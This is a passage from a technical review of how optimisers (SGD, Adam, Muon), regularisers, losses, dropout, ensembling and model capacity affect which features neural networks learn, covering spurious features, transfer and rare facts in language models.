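Training in several rounds multiplies the compute needed and often leaves a larger model. Researchers have also tried to make a network learn and keep more features in a single ordinary run by changing the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), the loss, or the penalties added to the loss. Some of these changes make a network learn its features more evenly, but it then also picks up weak spurious features sooner and can miss structure that different parts of the data share.

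### Three ways to update the weights

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples. If G is the gradient for a weight matrix W and η is the learning rate, each step makes the change

W ← W − ηG.

In plain SGD, a weight with a gradient ten times as large moves ten times as far. Most SGD runs also use momentum, which adds a decaying sum of earlier gradients to the current one.

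Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, keeps a running average m of each weight's recent gradients and a running average v of their squares. It changes the weight by −η·m/√v, where η is the learning rate. If the gradient stays the same from step to step, m/√v is +1 or −1 whatever the gradient's size, so weights with small gradients move about as fast as weights with large ones. Without the running averages, Adam becomes the sign update, which uses only the sign of each gradient.

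Muon is a newer optimiser, and DeepSeek used it to train its language model DeepSeek-V4. It evens out directions instead of individual weights. Singular value decomposition splits the gradient matrix, including momentum, into directions, G = USVᵀ, where S contains their strengths. Muon sets every nonzero strength to 1:

W ← W − ηUVᵀ.

In practice it uses a fast approximation to the decomposition.

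Suppose, for example, that the gradient matrix has rows (1.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.1), so it contains two directions with strengths 2 and 0.2. SGD keeps this ratio of ten to one. The sign update makes four equal changes because all four entries are positive, and this removes the weaker direction. Muon's update has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which gives both directions the same strength. Adam therefore evens out two features only if they depend on different weights, while Muon does so whenever they form separate directions in the gradient.

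### Adam and a second feature

*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee et al., 2025) proves that gradient descent and the sign update can learn different features from the same data. The data are points in a plane, and one class forms a single cluster on the left. The other class forms two clusters on the right, one above the horizontal axis and one below it. A vertical line separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary bends around the left-hand cluster and uses both coordinates.

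The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and fixed output weights. Under gradient descent with very small steps, every hidden unit ends up pointing along the horizontal axis, so the boundary is straight. Under the sign update, the units that favour the two-cluster class end up at 45 degrees to that axis, some pointing up and some down, and the boundary bends. The vertical part of the gradient is often small, but the sign update takes equally large steps in both directions.

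These theorems assume unlimited data and a loss that falls in direct proportion to the margin. With such a loss, an example's training signal never fades, so gradient starvation cannot explain the straight boundary. The proof covers Adam without its running averages. For Adam with slowly changing averages, Vasudeva and colleagues analyse a simpler case, in which each cluster shrinks to a point, and find a smaller difference between the optimisers.

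On the cluster data, the bent boundary barely improves accuracy. With 5,000 training examples, Adam's test accuracy was 0.32 points higher than gradient descent's. The gaps were larger when the data contained a spurious feature. In one task, zeros had a red patch in the corner, and ones and twos had a green patch. When Vasudeva and colleagues swapped the colours at test time, a network trained with SGD scored 66.6%, and one trained with Adam scored 86%.

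They also trained ResNet-18s from random weights on a version of MNIST-CIFAR in which the photograph predicted every label and the digit predicted 95% of them. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Test | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Full images | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| Digit replaced with black | 1.7% | 20.6% |
| Full images, last layer refitted | 71.0% | 84.7% |

Both networks mostly followed the digit when it was wrong. The last row suggests that Adam produced better features for the photographs. Both networks started with random features, so those cannot explain the gap of almost 14 points. The learning rates might explain part of it, because each optimiser was tried with only one initial rate, and SGD's was 0.001, which is low for training such a network from scratch. Such settings mattered a great deal in Puli and colleagues' runs on CelebA.

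Results on the standard benchmarks are mixed. Adam raised worst-group accuracy from 72.0% to 73.4% on Waterbirds and from 67.6% to 68.2% on CelebA, but both gains are smaller than the variation between runs. Gains were much larger on the text datasets, from 54.4% to 67.2% on MultiNLI and from 43.7% to 69.6% on CivilComments. However, average accuracy on CivilComments also rose by almost 11 points. SGD often trains language models poorly, so Adam may have produced a better network overall without specifically helping it learn neglected features.

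In another experiment, using Adam instead of SGD seemed to strengthen one feature and weaken another. The inputs were strings of 50 bits. A complex function of eight bits always gave the label, and one other bit matched the label 90% of the time. Vasudeva and colleagues refitted the last layer to predict each feature in turn and measured the correlation between its predictions and the true values. The correlation was higher with Adam than with SGD for the complex feature (0.87 against 0.51) and lower for the single bit (0.36 against 0.78). Adam's representation was better for this task but not richer in the sense of holding more features, because it held less of the simple one.

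### Muon learns every direction at one speed

Dragutinović and colleagues analyse an idealised Muon that has no momentum and decomposes each gradient exactly. In a two-layer linear network, gradient descent on a direction of strength s is slow at first because each layer's weight grows in proportion to the other, and both start small. Idealised Muon removes this dependence. Each of the two weights grows at a constant rate of 1, so after time t their product is

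u = w₁w₂ = t²,

until it reaches s and stops. The time needed is therefore √s. This holds for every direction, and the weak ones finish first because they have less far to go.

| | s = 4 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, time to reach 99% of s | 1.61 | 5.75 |
| Idealised Muon, time to reach s | 2 | 1 |

The times in the two rows are not comparable, but the order of learning is. Gradient descent has barely started learning the weak direction when it has almost finished the strong one, whereas idealised Muon finishes the weak direction when the strong one has reached 1, a quarter of its final value. Both methods reach the same solution in this network if training lasts long enough. The difference matters if training stops early, or if the features learned first affect which ones are learned later, as they can in nonlinear networks.

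Dragutinović and colleagues tested this on MNIST digits with one extra lit pixel, whose position indicated the digit. Either the pixel or the handwriting was enough to predict every training label. They trained a small convolutional network with each optimiser, then tested it on images without the pixel and on images where the pixel indicated the wrong digit.

SGD relied on the handwriting alone for much longer, while Muon began using the pixel early. By the end of training, the SGD network mostly followed the handwriting when the two conflicted, and the Muon network mostly followed the pixel. The result depended on the pixel's brightness. When the pixel was dim, the handwriting was the dominant feature and SGD reached the higher peak accuracy on digits without the pixel. Muon did better when the pixel was bright, which made this spurious feature dominant. The pattern was similar when only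 90% or 95% of training images had the pixel.

This limits what one can conclude from the results for Adam. An optimiser that learns features evenly protects against a spurious feature that would otherwise dominate, but it gives a faint spurious feature more influence than SGD would. A developer would need to know which case applies, and cannot tell from the training labels.

Dragutinović and colleagues also fitted linear probes to the last hidden layer during training. Under both optimisers, the probes decoded the handwriting and the pixel perfectly, even on images where the two indicated different classes. The choice of optimiser mostly changed how much the network's answers depended on each feature, not whether the feature was present in that layer. Refitting the last layer would probably have removed most of the difference.

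### Losing shared structure

Learning in order of strength can help a network find a rule that many parts of the data share. Dragutinović and colleagues show this with a toy version of a network that handles text, images and sound. Their task has seven input domains and seven output domains. Each input domain has its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and the network must turn each number into a fixed vector. The domains have separate input and output layers but share one hidden layer. Training covers only 14 of the 49 possible pairs of input and output domains.

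SGD gave the correct answer for all 49 pairs. Its hidden layer had about four significant directions, the number the task needs. Idealised Muon memorised the 14 training pairs separately. It fitted them perfectly but failed on most of the others, and its hidden layer used many more directions.

Under gradient descent, a pathway that serves all the pairs grows faster than one that serves a single pair, because it receives gradient from every pair. The shared pathway therefore removes most of the error before the separate pathways can develop. Idealised Muon discards the size of the gradient, so the shared pathway no longer grows faster than the others.

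Dragutinović and colleagues found a similar difference in a small transformer. They trained it to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3, then tested it on steps of −2. It handled the new step almost as well as a step of 2 when trained with SGD, but not when trained with Muon or Adam. However, SGD also failed when they switched from squared error to cross-entropy, added layer normalisation, or added the fully connected layers that ordinary transformers have. Language models use all three, so the experiment gives little reason to expect SGD to find more shared structure in them.

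### When an optimiser's advantage depends on the noise

Zhang and Liu (2026), in *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, trained networks with one hidden layer on artificial tasks and compared Muon, Adam and SGD with momentum. In one task, the label was the majority vote of 17 independent signs. A single stronger cue agreed with the label about 90% of the time in training and half the time in the test. Muon relied on the cue most. When the cue was wrong, Muon's accuracy was 24.7%, against 35.7% for SGD and 38.3% for Adam. Without the cue, all three learned the majority vote and scored about 80%.

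In another task, one rule determined the label in 60% of examples, a second in 30% and a third in 10%. On the rarest rule, networks trained with Muon reached 67.6% accuracy, while those trained with SGD and Adam reached about 56%. Zhang and Liu then repeated the training with the weights from the background-noise inputs fixed at their random starting values, so the network still received the noise but could not adapt to it. Accuracy on the rarest rule rose to 84.9% for SGD, 88.6% for Adam and 84.4% for Muon.

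Muon's 12-point lead over SGD had disappeared, although the rule was just as rare as before. The difference between the optimisers therefore depended on how they adapted to the noise, not only on how evenly they learned the common and rare rules. Muon's lead also came with extreme overconfidence. In the first round of experiments, its average cross-entropy loss on test data was 48, compared with 0.6 for SGD.

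A third task surrounded 80 useful inputs with 3,044 irrelevant ones. All 20 optimiser configurations that Zhang and Liu tried stayed at chance on the hardest half of the examples. Freezing the weights from the irrelevant inputs raised accuracy on those examples to between 68% and 71% with SGD, Adam and Muon. Blanking out the irrelevant inputs after ordinary training did not help. However, Zhang and Liu did not refit the last layer, so the useful features may have been present but unused. Freezing also cut the number of trainable weights from about 800,000 to 21,000, which may account for some of the gain. The method relied on knowing in advance which inputs were irrelevant.

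Yunis found that Muon also fails to make a network use the photographs in MNIST-CIFAR when the digit predicts every label. Muon can strengthen a weak direction only if the gradient contains one, and a feature that takes several layers to compute may not appear in the gradient until the network has built part of it. Vasudeva and colleagues' version of the dataset was easier in this respect because the digit failed to predict the label on 5% of the training examples, and those examples kept producing a signal.

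### Weight decay removes weak directions

Weight decay affects the number of features more directly than the choice of optimiser does. In the two-layer linear network, it adds ½λ(w₁² + w₂²) to the error ½(s − w₁w₂)². With equal weights, the penalty is λu, and the total is lowest at

u = s − λ, or at u = 0 if λ is larger than s.

Weight decay therefore subtracts the same amount from the strength of every direction. With λ = 1, a direction of strength 4 ends at 3 and a direction of strength 1 ends at 0, no matter how long training lasts. Without weight decay, gradient descent would eventually learn both.

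Yunis found a similar effect in practical networks for image classification, image generation, speech recognition and language modelling. In all four, stronger weight decay concentrated the weight matrices in fewer directions, and very strong weight decay shrank the weights almost to zero. Moderate weight decay could improve performance on test data. Yunis suggests that the right number of directions depends on the task. Language modelling may need many because the network has to memorise rare words, while sorting photographs into ten classes may need few.

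This may explain why weight decay helped on CIFAR-10 in Zhang and Bottou's transfer experiment but lowered the CIFAR-100 probe's accuracy by about 20 points. A network that has kept only the directions it needs for ten classes has few that help separate a hundred. This would also explain why features trained on a hundred classes lost little accuracy when the probe had to separate only ten. The evidence is indirect, because Yunis measured the weights, while Zhang and Bottou measured how well a classifier could use the features.

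### Losses that separate the classes

Changes to the loss can also make features less transferable. *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (Kornblith et al., 2021) compared image networks trained on ImageNet with different losses and penalties. Many of the alternatives beat ordinary cross-entropy on ImageNet, including label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less certain answers. But linear classifiers fitted to their frozen features did substantially worse on other datasets.

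They traced the difference to class separation. Losses that did better on ImageNet tended to pack examples of the same class more tightly, relative to the spread of all examples. This makes the original classes easy to tell apart but discards differences within a class. If every photograph of a dog breed lands on nearly the same point, no linear classifier can tell the puppies from the adults.

The network seems to lose information in its later layers. Representations trained with different loss functions differed noticeably only in the last few layers, and the choice of loss function made little difference after fine-tuning on the new task. A probe on the last layer may therefore overstate how much information the whole network has lost, but it is still the right measure for a developer who wants to reuse the frozen features.

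### Spectral decoupling

Pezeshki and colleagues designed spectral decoupling to counter gradient starvation. It replaces the penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs. For two classes and an output f, the loss on an example becomes

log(1 + e^(−m)) + (λ/2)·f²,

where m is the margin. Since f² = m², the loss is lowest when 1/(1 + e^m) = λm. With λ = 0.1, this happens at a margin of about 1.6. Beyond that point, the penalty outweighs the benefit of greater confidence. A dominant feature can therefore no longer lower the loss by driving the margin of the easy examples ever higher.

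The penalty also pushes every example towards the same margin, which may be its more important effect. In Puli and colleagues' linear task, this favours the core feature. The shortcut fails on some examples, so a classifier that uses it can give all examples the same margin only by memorising those exceptions.

The penalty does not protect against a shortcut that never fails. In the earlier linear example, where a is three times as large as b and both match every label, the gradient of the penalty is proportional to the feature values, just like the gradient of the original loss. Feature a therefore still supplies nine tenths of the output, and the penalty only makes the output smaller. Yunis also notes that the method requires data in which no single simple feature predicts every label. This is consistent with the method's failure on Teney and colleagues' four-block images.

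A second reservation comes from Kornblith and colleagues, who tested alternatives to the usual cross-entropy loss. Adding a penalty on the squared outputs raised accuracy on ImageNet but made the features less useful for other tasks. A penalty that keeps one feature from dominating the output therefore does not necessarily produce a richer representation.

### Flat minima and large steps

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is designed to find weights where the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. Each step first moves the weights W a short distance ρ uphill along the gradient G, to W + ρG/‖G‖, and computes a new gradient there. It then returns to W and takes a normal step with the new gradient.

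*Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning* (Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan, 2024) argues that the method's uphill step balances features by temporarily weakening those the network has already learned well, which leaves more error for the others to correct. With cross-entropy, an example with a margin of 5 contributes a signal of about 0.007. If the uphill step lowers its margin to 3, the signal is about seven times as large, at 0.047, and every feature in the example benefits. The paper reports better features on CelebA, Waterbirds, MNIST-CIFAR and several datasets with shifts between domains.

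A year earlier, Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features*. SAM reduced the number of directions the features occupied across several kinds of network and training task. In a simple network, it did so by switching off many hidden units entirely. Both findings can be true, because a network can represent a neglected feature better while using fewer directions overall. But the conflict makes SAM's success on datasets with a known spurious feature weak evidence that it would help on unrelated tasks.

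Flatness is a poor guide to robustness. Vasudeva and colleagues cite earlier work in which SGD reached flatter minima than Adam, and other work in which flatter minima sometimes performed worse on shifted data. If SAM improves features, the cause is more likely to be how it reweights the training signal than the flatness of the final solution.

Large learning rates raise the same problem. *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues, 2022) reported that large steps make the weights bounce between the sides of a valley in the loss, and that this noise pushes the network towards simpler solutions with fewer active features. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) found that high rates made networks rely less on spurious features. The same networks were easier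 to compress and separated the classes more sharply.

That combination helps on the training task, even when a known spurious feature stops being predictive. But Kornblith and colleagues linked sharper class separation to worse transfer, so a setting can make a network rely on the right feature for one task while leaving it with fewer features for other tasks.

### Very large dropout

Dropout sets a random selection of a network's internal values to zero at each training step. Common rates are between 10% and 50%. In *Fine-tuning with Very Large Dropout* (2024), Zhang and Bottou raise the rate to about 90% and apply it to the features that enter the last layer. About 205 of the 2,048 features in a ResNet50 remain at each step, and the network has to classify the examples using only those.

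This works against gradient starvation because a dominant feature is usually missing. Suppose features a and b each predict the label and each occupy one of the 2,048 values. At a dropout rate of 90%, a is missing in nine out of ten steps where b is present. The network can't use a to classify the example in those steps, so b still receives a strong training signal. At a dropout rate of 10%, a would be present in nine out of ten steps where b is present.

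Zhang and Bottou fine-tuned pretrained networks with very large dropout and tested them on images from domains that were not in the fine-tuning data. A single run was more accurate on these new domains than either an ensemble of fine-tuned networks or a network made by averaging the weights of several fine-tuned networks. It took roughly the compute of one fine-tuning run, while the other two methods require several.

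The method needs a pretrained network. Zhang and Bottou found it nearly impossible to train a deep network from scratch with such high dropout rates. An untrained network has no useful features and must build them through many layers, from a training signal that passes through a different random tenth of its last-layer features at every step. A pretrained network already has many useful features. When the new dataset is small compared with the network, fine-tuning changes the network's output almost linearly, so it mostly adjusts the weight given to each existing feature. Very large dropout spreads that weight over more features.

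The results are therefore better evidence about how networks use features than about how they learn them. Dropout during fine-tuning is unlikely to supply a feature that pretraining never produced. Milder dropout during pretraining does not seem to supply the missing features either, because in Kornblith and colleagues' comparison, dropout before the last layer also improved ImageNet accuracy but reduced transfer.

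Dropout also removes individual values, but a network can spread one feature over many of them. At a dropout rate of 90%, a dominant feature copied across 20 values disappears completely in about 12% of steps. One copied across 200 values almost never does, so training can keep relying on it.

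## Evidence from language models and other large-scale pretraining

Most of the experiments so far train image classifiers on a fixed set of labels. Once a dominant feature predicts the label, training does little to make the network learn others. Language models instead learn to predict each token, a word or part of a word, from the text around it, and they train on billions or trillions of tokens from many kinds of text. There are two reasons to expect this to help them learn more features.

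One difference is that language-model targets contain more information than class labels. Song and colleagues' limit on the total signal for all features is about 3.3 bits with ten classes, while a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows up to 15.6 bits per token. The actual amount per token is lower because text is partly predictable, but a page has hundreds of tokens, and a feature that doesn't help predict one may help predict the next.

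The other reason is that in varied data, a shortcut that works in one kind of text often fails in another, and these failures keep producing a gradient. Yunis describes current practice as growing the training data until they cover every combination of features, in the hope that the model learns them all.

Neither reason guarantees that training will find many useful features. A feature that saves 10 bits on one token in a million lowers the average loss by only 0.00001 bits per token, so its training signal is very weak. A large network can also memorise the cases where a shortcut fails, as Puli and colleagues' linear classifier did.

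### Predicting masked words

Chiang (2021) argues theoretically in *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* that a broad objective helps. A masked language model such as BERT learns by filling in words hidden at random. Suppose a sentence consists of a word X₁ that often occurs with the label Y, and a context X₂ that fully determines Y. In hate-speech detection, X₁ might be the name of a minority group. A classifier trained from scratch tends to rely on X₁ because it is simpler than the context.

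A masked language model has to predict X₁ from X₂, so it learns Π = P(X₁ | X₂), the probability of each possible word given the context. Chiang proves that Π carries at least as much information about the label as the word itself does:

1. Π captures everything the context reveals about the word, so given Π, the word and the context are independent.
2. The context determines the label, so given Π, the word and the label are independent too.
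3. The word therefore adds nothing to what Π reveals about the label, and I(X₁; Y) ≤ I(Π; Y), where I is mutual information.

Chiang also shows that a linear classifier can learn from Π about as quickly as a classifier can learn from the word. Pretraining therefore turns the complicated context into a feature as simple as the shortcut.

To test this, Chiang pretrained BERT-style models, varying which words they had to predict, and evaluated them on two tasks. The first was hate-speech detection, with training data chosen so that every hateful example named a minority group. The second was recognising names of people, places and organisations, with unfamiliar names substituted at test time.

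| Pretraining | Harmless comments naming a group that the model flagged | F1 score on unfamiliar names |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3% | 38.7 |
| Random words hidden | 25.1% | 56.5 |
| Spurious words never hidden | 32.5% | 53.2 |
| As many other words left visible instead | 25.7% | 56.5 |

The pretraining text was the task's own training set, so the gains came from the objective and not from extra text. The last two rows isolate the effect that the theorem describes. Predicting the spurious words accounts for about 7 of the 21 points by which pretraining lowered false alarms. The rest came from predicting the other words, a benefit the theorem doesn't explain. Pretraining reduced the model's reliance on group names but didn't remove it, since the model still flagged a quarter of the harmless comments.

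### Training on images without labels

In contrastive training, a network sees two altered versions of each photograph and learns to match them within a large batch. One feature can still dominate, even though no labels limit what the network needs to learn. Chen, Luo and Li (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, built datasets with competing features and found that a few bits of an easy feature shared by both versions could suppress the other features, or even prevent the network from learning them.

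If each photograph carries a 20-bit code that survives the alterations, there are about a million possible codes. In a batch of 4,096 photographs, the chance that any other photograph has the same code as a given one is about 0.4%. A network that detects the code can therefore match nearly every pair, leaving almost no signal for learning about the objects. This is gradient starvation without labels. The distribution of colours in a photograph can act as such a code, which is one reason these methods alter the colours.

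Robinson and colleagues (2021), in *Can Contrastive Learning Avoid Shortcut Solutions?*, found that making the matching task harder improved some features but suppressed others that the network had represented well. They reduced the suppression by altering the features directly during training. Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, trace feature suppression to gradient descent's bias toward simpler solutions. Their theory suggests larger representations and better alterations of the input data as remedies.

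These results fit those of Zhang and Bottou, who found that joining several networks helped less when the networks were trained without labels, but still helped a little. These results also show how much contrastive training depends on people choosing alterations that destroy the shortcuts. Yunis points out that it is unclear how to choose such alterations for a task as general as language modelling.

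### Several language models or one larger one

Spending on computation for pretraining grows about fourfold each year, while the supply of web text grows by about 3%. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) therefore ask how best to use a fixed amount of text when computation is unlimited. They train on 200 million tokens of web text and measure the loss on held-out text from the same source.

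With ordinary settings, adding parameters or passes through the data eventually makes the loss worse. To prevent this, they tune the weight decay, learning rate and number of passes separately for each model size. The largest models need about 30 times the usual weight decay. The loss then falls steadily with size, and they fit the curve

L(N) = A/N^α + E

to four models with between 150 million and 1.4 billion parameters. With N in billions, the fit is 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43. The first term roughly halves each time the model doubles in size, so 3.43 is the estimated loss of an infinitely large model.

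Each ensemble averages the next-token scores of models with 300 million parameters each, which differ only in their starting weights and the order of their training data. As more models are added, the loss falls toward an estimated limit of 3.34, and the gap to that limit shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of models.

| Model or ensemble | Loss |
|---|---|
| Best single model with 300 million parameters | 3.57 |
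| One model of infinite size (estimated) | 3.43 |
| Infinitely many 300-million-parameter models (estimated) | 3.34 |
| The same, with settings tuned for ensembles (estimated) | 3.27 |
| Infinitely many models of infinite size (estimated) | 3.17 |
| Eight 300-million-parameter models | 3.32 |
| One 300-million-parameter model distilled from the eight | 3.36 |

The curve for a single model has three adjustable numbers and only four data points, so the fit is weak evidence that the curve has the right shape. But repeating the procedure with three random seeds changed the limits by at most 0.02, much less than the gap of 0.09. The advantage also doesn't depend on extrapolating the ensemble curve, because an ensemble of three of the small models already does better than 3.43. The figure of 3.17 is less certain, since it comes from a curve fitted to the limits of other curves. Model size still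 matters, since ensembles of 150-million-parameter models have a worse limit than a single growing model.

Kim and colleagues explain the advantage of ensembles with Allen-Zhu and Li's multi-view theory, in which each network learns only some of several useful features and chance determines which. They found that the best ensembles used models trained with twice as many passes over the data and half as much weight decay as was best for a single model. They suggest that overfitting may help the members learn different views of the data. Overfitting could also make the members' errors more independent, so that averaging removes more of them. Kim and colleagues measured only the loss and benchmark scores, which can't distinguish these explanations.

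The distillation result shows that a small model has the capacity for most of the ensemble's improvement. A new 300-million-parameter model, trained on a mixture of the original text and text generated by the eight models, kept 83% of that improvement. However, a student trained in the same way on text from one model of its own size reached a loss of about 3.43, achieving more than half of the ensemble's improvement. Allen-Zhu and Li's theory can account for this, because a student with new starting weights may learn features that its teacher lacks. But the extra text might also act as regularisation, regardless of the teacher's features.

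The benefit of ensembling extends to some practical tasks. Kim and colleagues continued training the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. A single model trained this way averaged 35.8% on three mathematics benchmarks. An ensemble of eight averaged 40.6%, slightly above the 39.2% of a single model trained with standard settings on the full 73 billion tokens. All eight started from the same pretrained network, so they differed only in what they learned during the additional training.

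When more text is available, the ensemble's advantage can disappear. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) compares a pair of 300-million-parameter models with larger single models. The pair did about 1% better than a 750-million-parameter model trained on the same amount of data, although neither member did so alone. The difference was too small to resolve between the pair and a 600-million-parameter model trained on more data with nearly the same computation. The comparison is rough because the models were at different stages of their learning-rate schedules.

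### Moving to a different kind of text

Kim and colleagues' main comparison is in-distribution, but the argument for rich representations is mostly about new data. Yunis took small, eight-layer language models trained on BabiStories, a set of simple stories, and tested them on Simple English Wikipedia, which uses similar vocabulary but covers very different topics.

An ensemble of six models did slightly worse on the stories than one model three times as wide, but better on the Wikipedia text. This matches the pattern in image networks. Yunis does not report the wider model's loss, so the size of the ensemble's advantage is unclear.

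Yunis then trained the six models one after another, using four kinds of method to try to make them learn different features. The first penalised similarity between the models' internal representations, using the CKA measure that had worked for images. The second penalised similarity between their output probabilities. The other two gave more weight to tokens that an earlier model had predicted badly or was uncertain about.

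| Method | Loss on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|
| Different random seeds only | 7.68 |
| Penalty on similar representations, five versions | 7.69 to 7.72 |
| Penalty on similar outputs, three versions | 7.66 to 7.69 |
| More weight on badly predicted tokens, two versions | 7.65 to 7.66 |
| More weight on uncertain tokens, two versions | 7.65 |

The standard deviations are between 0.01 and 0.05, and the table gives the best result for each version after tuning. None of the methods clearly beats random seeds.

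Yunis infers that the similarity penalty failed because the models could satisfy it without changing their predictions. In the image networks, the penalty made both the representations and the gradients of the prediction loss less alike. In the language models, it made the representations less alike but left the gradients about as similar as before.

CKA compares tables of similarities between inputs, so adding activity that a model's later layers ignore can lower it. Suppose two models have the same table K, and such activity changes the second model's table to K + 3Z, where Z is as large as K but has no overlap with it. The CKA between the models then falls from 1 to 1/√(1 + 9), or about 0.32. The penalty drops by about two thirds, but both models still make the same predictions from the same features. Yunis tried comparing individual tokens, averages over tokens and random projections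 of the activity, and none of these helped.

Penalising similar outputs avoids this loophole, but it rewards a model for disagreeing with the earlier model even when the earlier model was right. Giving more weight to difficult tokens can waste effort on tokens that no model could predict. Yunis thinks the missing step is to find parts of the data that lead to different solutions without introducing new spurious patterns.

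The high absolute losses are another reason for caution. A loss of 7.68 is equivalent to guessing uniformly among about 2,200 tokens, so these models could predict very little of the Wikipedia text. As with the Brier score, averaging predictions can lower the loss without adding any features, and the effect can be large when the models predict the text this poorly. If one model gives the correct token a probability of 0.01 and another gives it 0.0001, their losses average 6.9, but averaging their probabilities gives a loss of 5.3.

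The evidence from language models is therefore weaker than that from image networks. The largest model Kim and colleagues trained from scratch had 1.4 billion parameters, and Yunis's were much smaller. Frontier models are larger and learn from far more text, so they may miss fewer features or different ones. An experiment closer to those on image networks would join the internal features of several language models and fit linear probes to them for new tasks.

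### Lack of room

Yunis suggests that language modelling leaves a network with less spare capacity than image classification does. If so, a language model could lack a feature because it has too little capacity to represent it, rather than because other features reduced the training signal for it.

A layer with m dimensions can hold at most m features if each must have a direction at right angles to all the others. In superposition, the layer stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. This causes interference, but if only a few features are active at once, a nonlinear step can filter most of it out.

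Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, study when this works, using a simple model from earlier research. The input x lists the values of n features, most of them zero. The model compresses x to m numbers, h = Wx, and then tries to recover it as

y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b),

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each column of W is the direction for one feature. If the column is close to zero, the model has dropped that feature.

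With 10,000 equally common features, of which 50 were active on average, narrow models sorted the features into two groups. One group had directions of nearly equal length and the other had almost none, although nothing distinguished the features in advance. As the width increased, the first group grew until it included every feature. If E is the average number of active features, the width at which this happens is roughly proportional to

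E · log(n/E).

Here, that is 50 × 5.3, or about 265, up to a constant factor, so a few hundred dimensions can be enough for 10,000 features. The threshold arises because dropping a feature increases the loss by the same amount at any width, while keeping it adds interference that falls as the model gets wider.

When some features are more common than others, the model represents them in order from most to least common and gives the common ones more of the available space. Uneven frequencies lower the overall loss but raise the width needed to represent every feature.

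This differs from gradient starvation because the model drops features even at its best solution, so longer training would not restore them. The remedy also differs, because if all models drop the same rare features, a wider model can recover them but combining several models will not. Limited capacity can't be the main reason for the ensemble's advantage in Kim and colleagues' experiment, because the ensembles beat the estimated limit for a model of unlimited size and a single small student model kept most of the gain.

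Capacity does seem to matter for narrow language models. Guo and colleagues cite work in which students distilled from a large language model stopped improving below a critical width, as the theory predicts. But the model Guo and colleagues study leaves out much of what makes features hard to learn. It receives every feature as a separate input and has to reproduce them all, so it never has to build a feature or choose between two that predict the same label.

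### Rare facts

A network with enough capacity to learn rare things may still learn them too slowly. In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether an optimiser that strengthens weak directions helps. They trained a language model with 160 million parameters to answer questions about more than 200,000 invented people. A few of these people appeared very often in the training data, but most appeared rarely.

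The model soon gave nearly perfect answers about the people it saw most often, whether it was trained with SGD, Adam or Muon. For the rarest people, SGD did badly, Adam did better, and Muon did much better than Adam. Muon's results also varied less between runs.

To find out where Muon's advantage arises, Wang and colleagues used Muon for some of the model's weight matrices and Adam for the rest. Using Muon only for the matrices that determine which earlier tokens to attend to helped little. Using it for the matrices that carry information from those tokens, and for the feed-forward layers, greatly improved results on people who appear rarely in the training data. Earlier research suggests that these matrices store facts. On ordinary web text, the loss after 10,000 steps was 3.92 with Adam, 3.57 with Muon, and 3.59 with Muon only in the matrices thought to store facts.

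They explain this with a model of memory in which a matrix W turns a vector for a question, such as where the United Nations has its headquarters, into a vector for the answer. If the question and answer vectors for different facts are at right angles, each fact adds its own direction to the gradient, with a strength that depends on how often the fact appears. Muon gives all the directions equal strength, so the model learns common and rare facts at nearly the same rate.

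Wang and colleagues prove this for a single update that is large enough for the model to learn at least one fact well. With Muon, the worst-learned fact has nearly the same probability as the best-learned one. With gradient descent, the probability of the worst-learned fact shrinks towards zero as the number of facts grows. If a fifth of the facts make up 80% of the data, this probability shrinks almost in inverse proportion to the number of facts. Adam can behave like either method, depending on whether the facts share coordinates.

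In tests of this simple model, the gap between common and rare facts first widened and then narrowed as training continued. The model therefore does learn rare facts, though later than common ones, if training lasts long enough. But a real model's training may include a rare fact only a few times.

The facts also don't compete the way features a and b do, because knowing where one person works doesn't help answer a question about another. The experiment shows that Muon speeds up learning from weak signals, not that it finds a redundant feature. In Dragutinović and colleagues' experiments, the same tendency made networks pick up a faint spurious feature sooner and miss structure shared across tasks.

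### When fewer features work better

A larger set of features is not always an advantage for a new task. Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Representation Size*, analyse a simple form of pretraining that finds the directions of largest variance in unlabelled data and keeps the top m. A linear model then learns a new task from n labelled examples. When m is smaller than n, noise in the labels adds an error proportional to

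(m/n) / (1 − m/n).

With 2,000 examples, keeping 1,000 directions gives a factor of 1, while keeping 200 gives 0.11. Dropping directions therefore reduces the effect of noise, but it may also remove information the task needs. In this theory, a small representation works best when pretraining data are plentiful, labels are scarce and the task depends on the strongest directions. With little pretraining data, the directions that matter can't be identified, so keeping them all works better. Keeping most of them is also better when labels are plentiful.

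Njaradi and colleagues found a similar pattern in Pythia, a family of language models with versions saved throughout pretraining. They fitted linear probes to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. With 2,000 labelled examples, later versions did best when the probe used fewer directions. With many more examples, the probe did best when it used all or nearly all directions. The results were similar across nine language tasks and two model sizes.

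In these tests, directions were selected after pretraining, so a developer could keep the full representation and choose different directions for each task. Permanently discarding weak directions would be riskier. With only about 100 labelled examples, the probe again did best with many directions. Njaradi and colleagues attribute this to a poor match between the task and the directions of largest variance.
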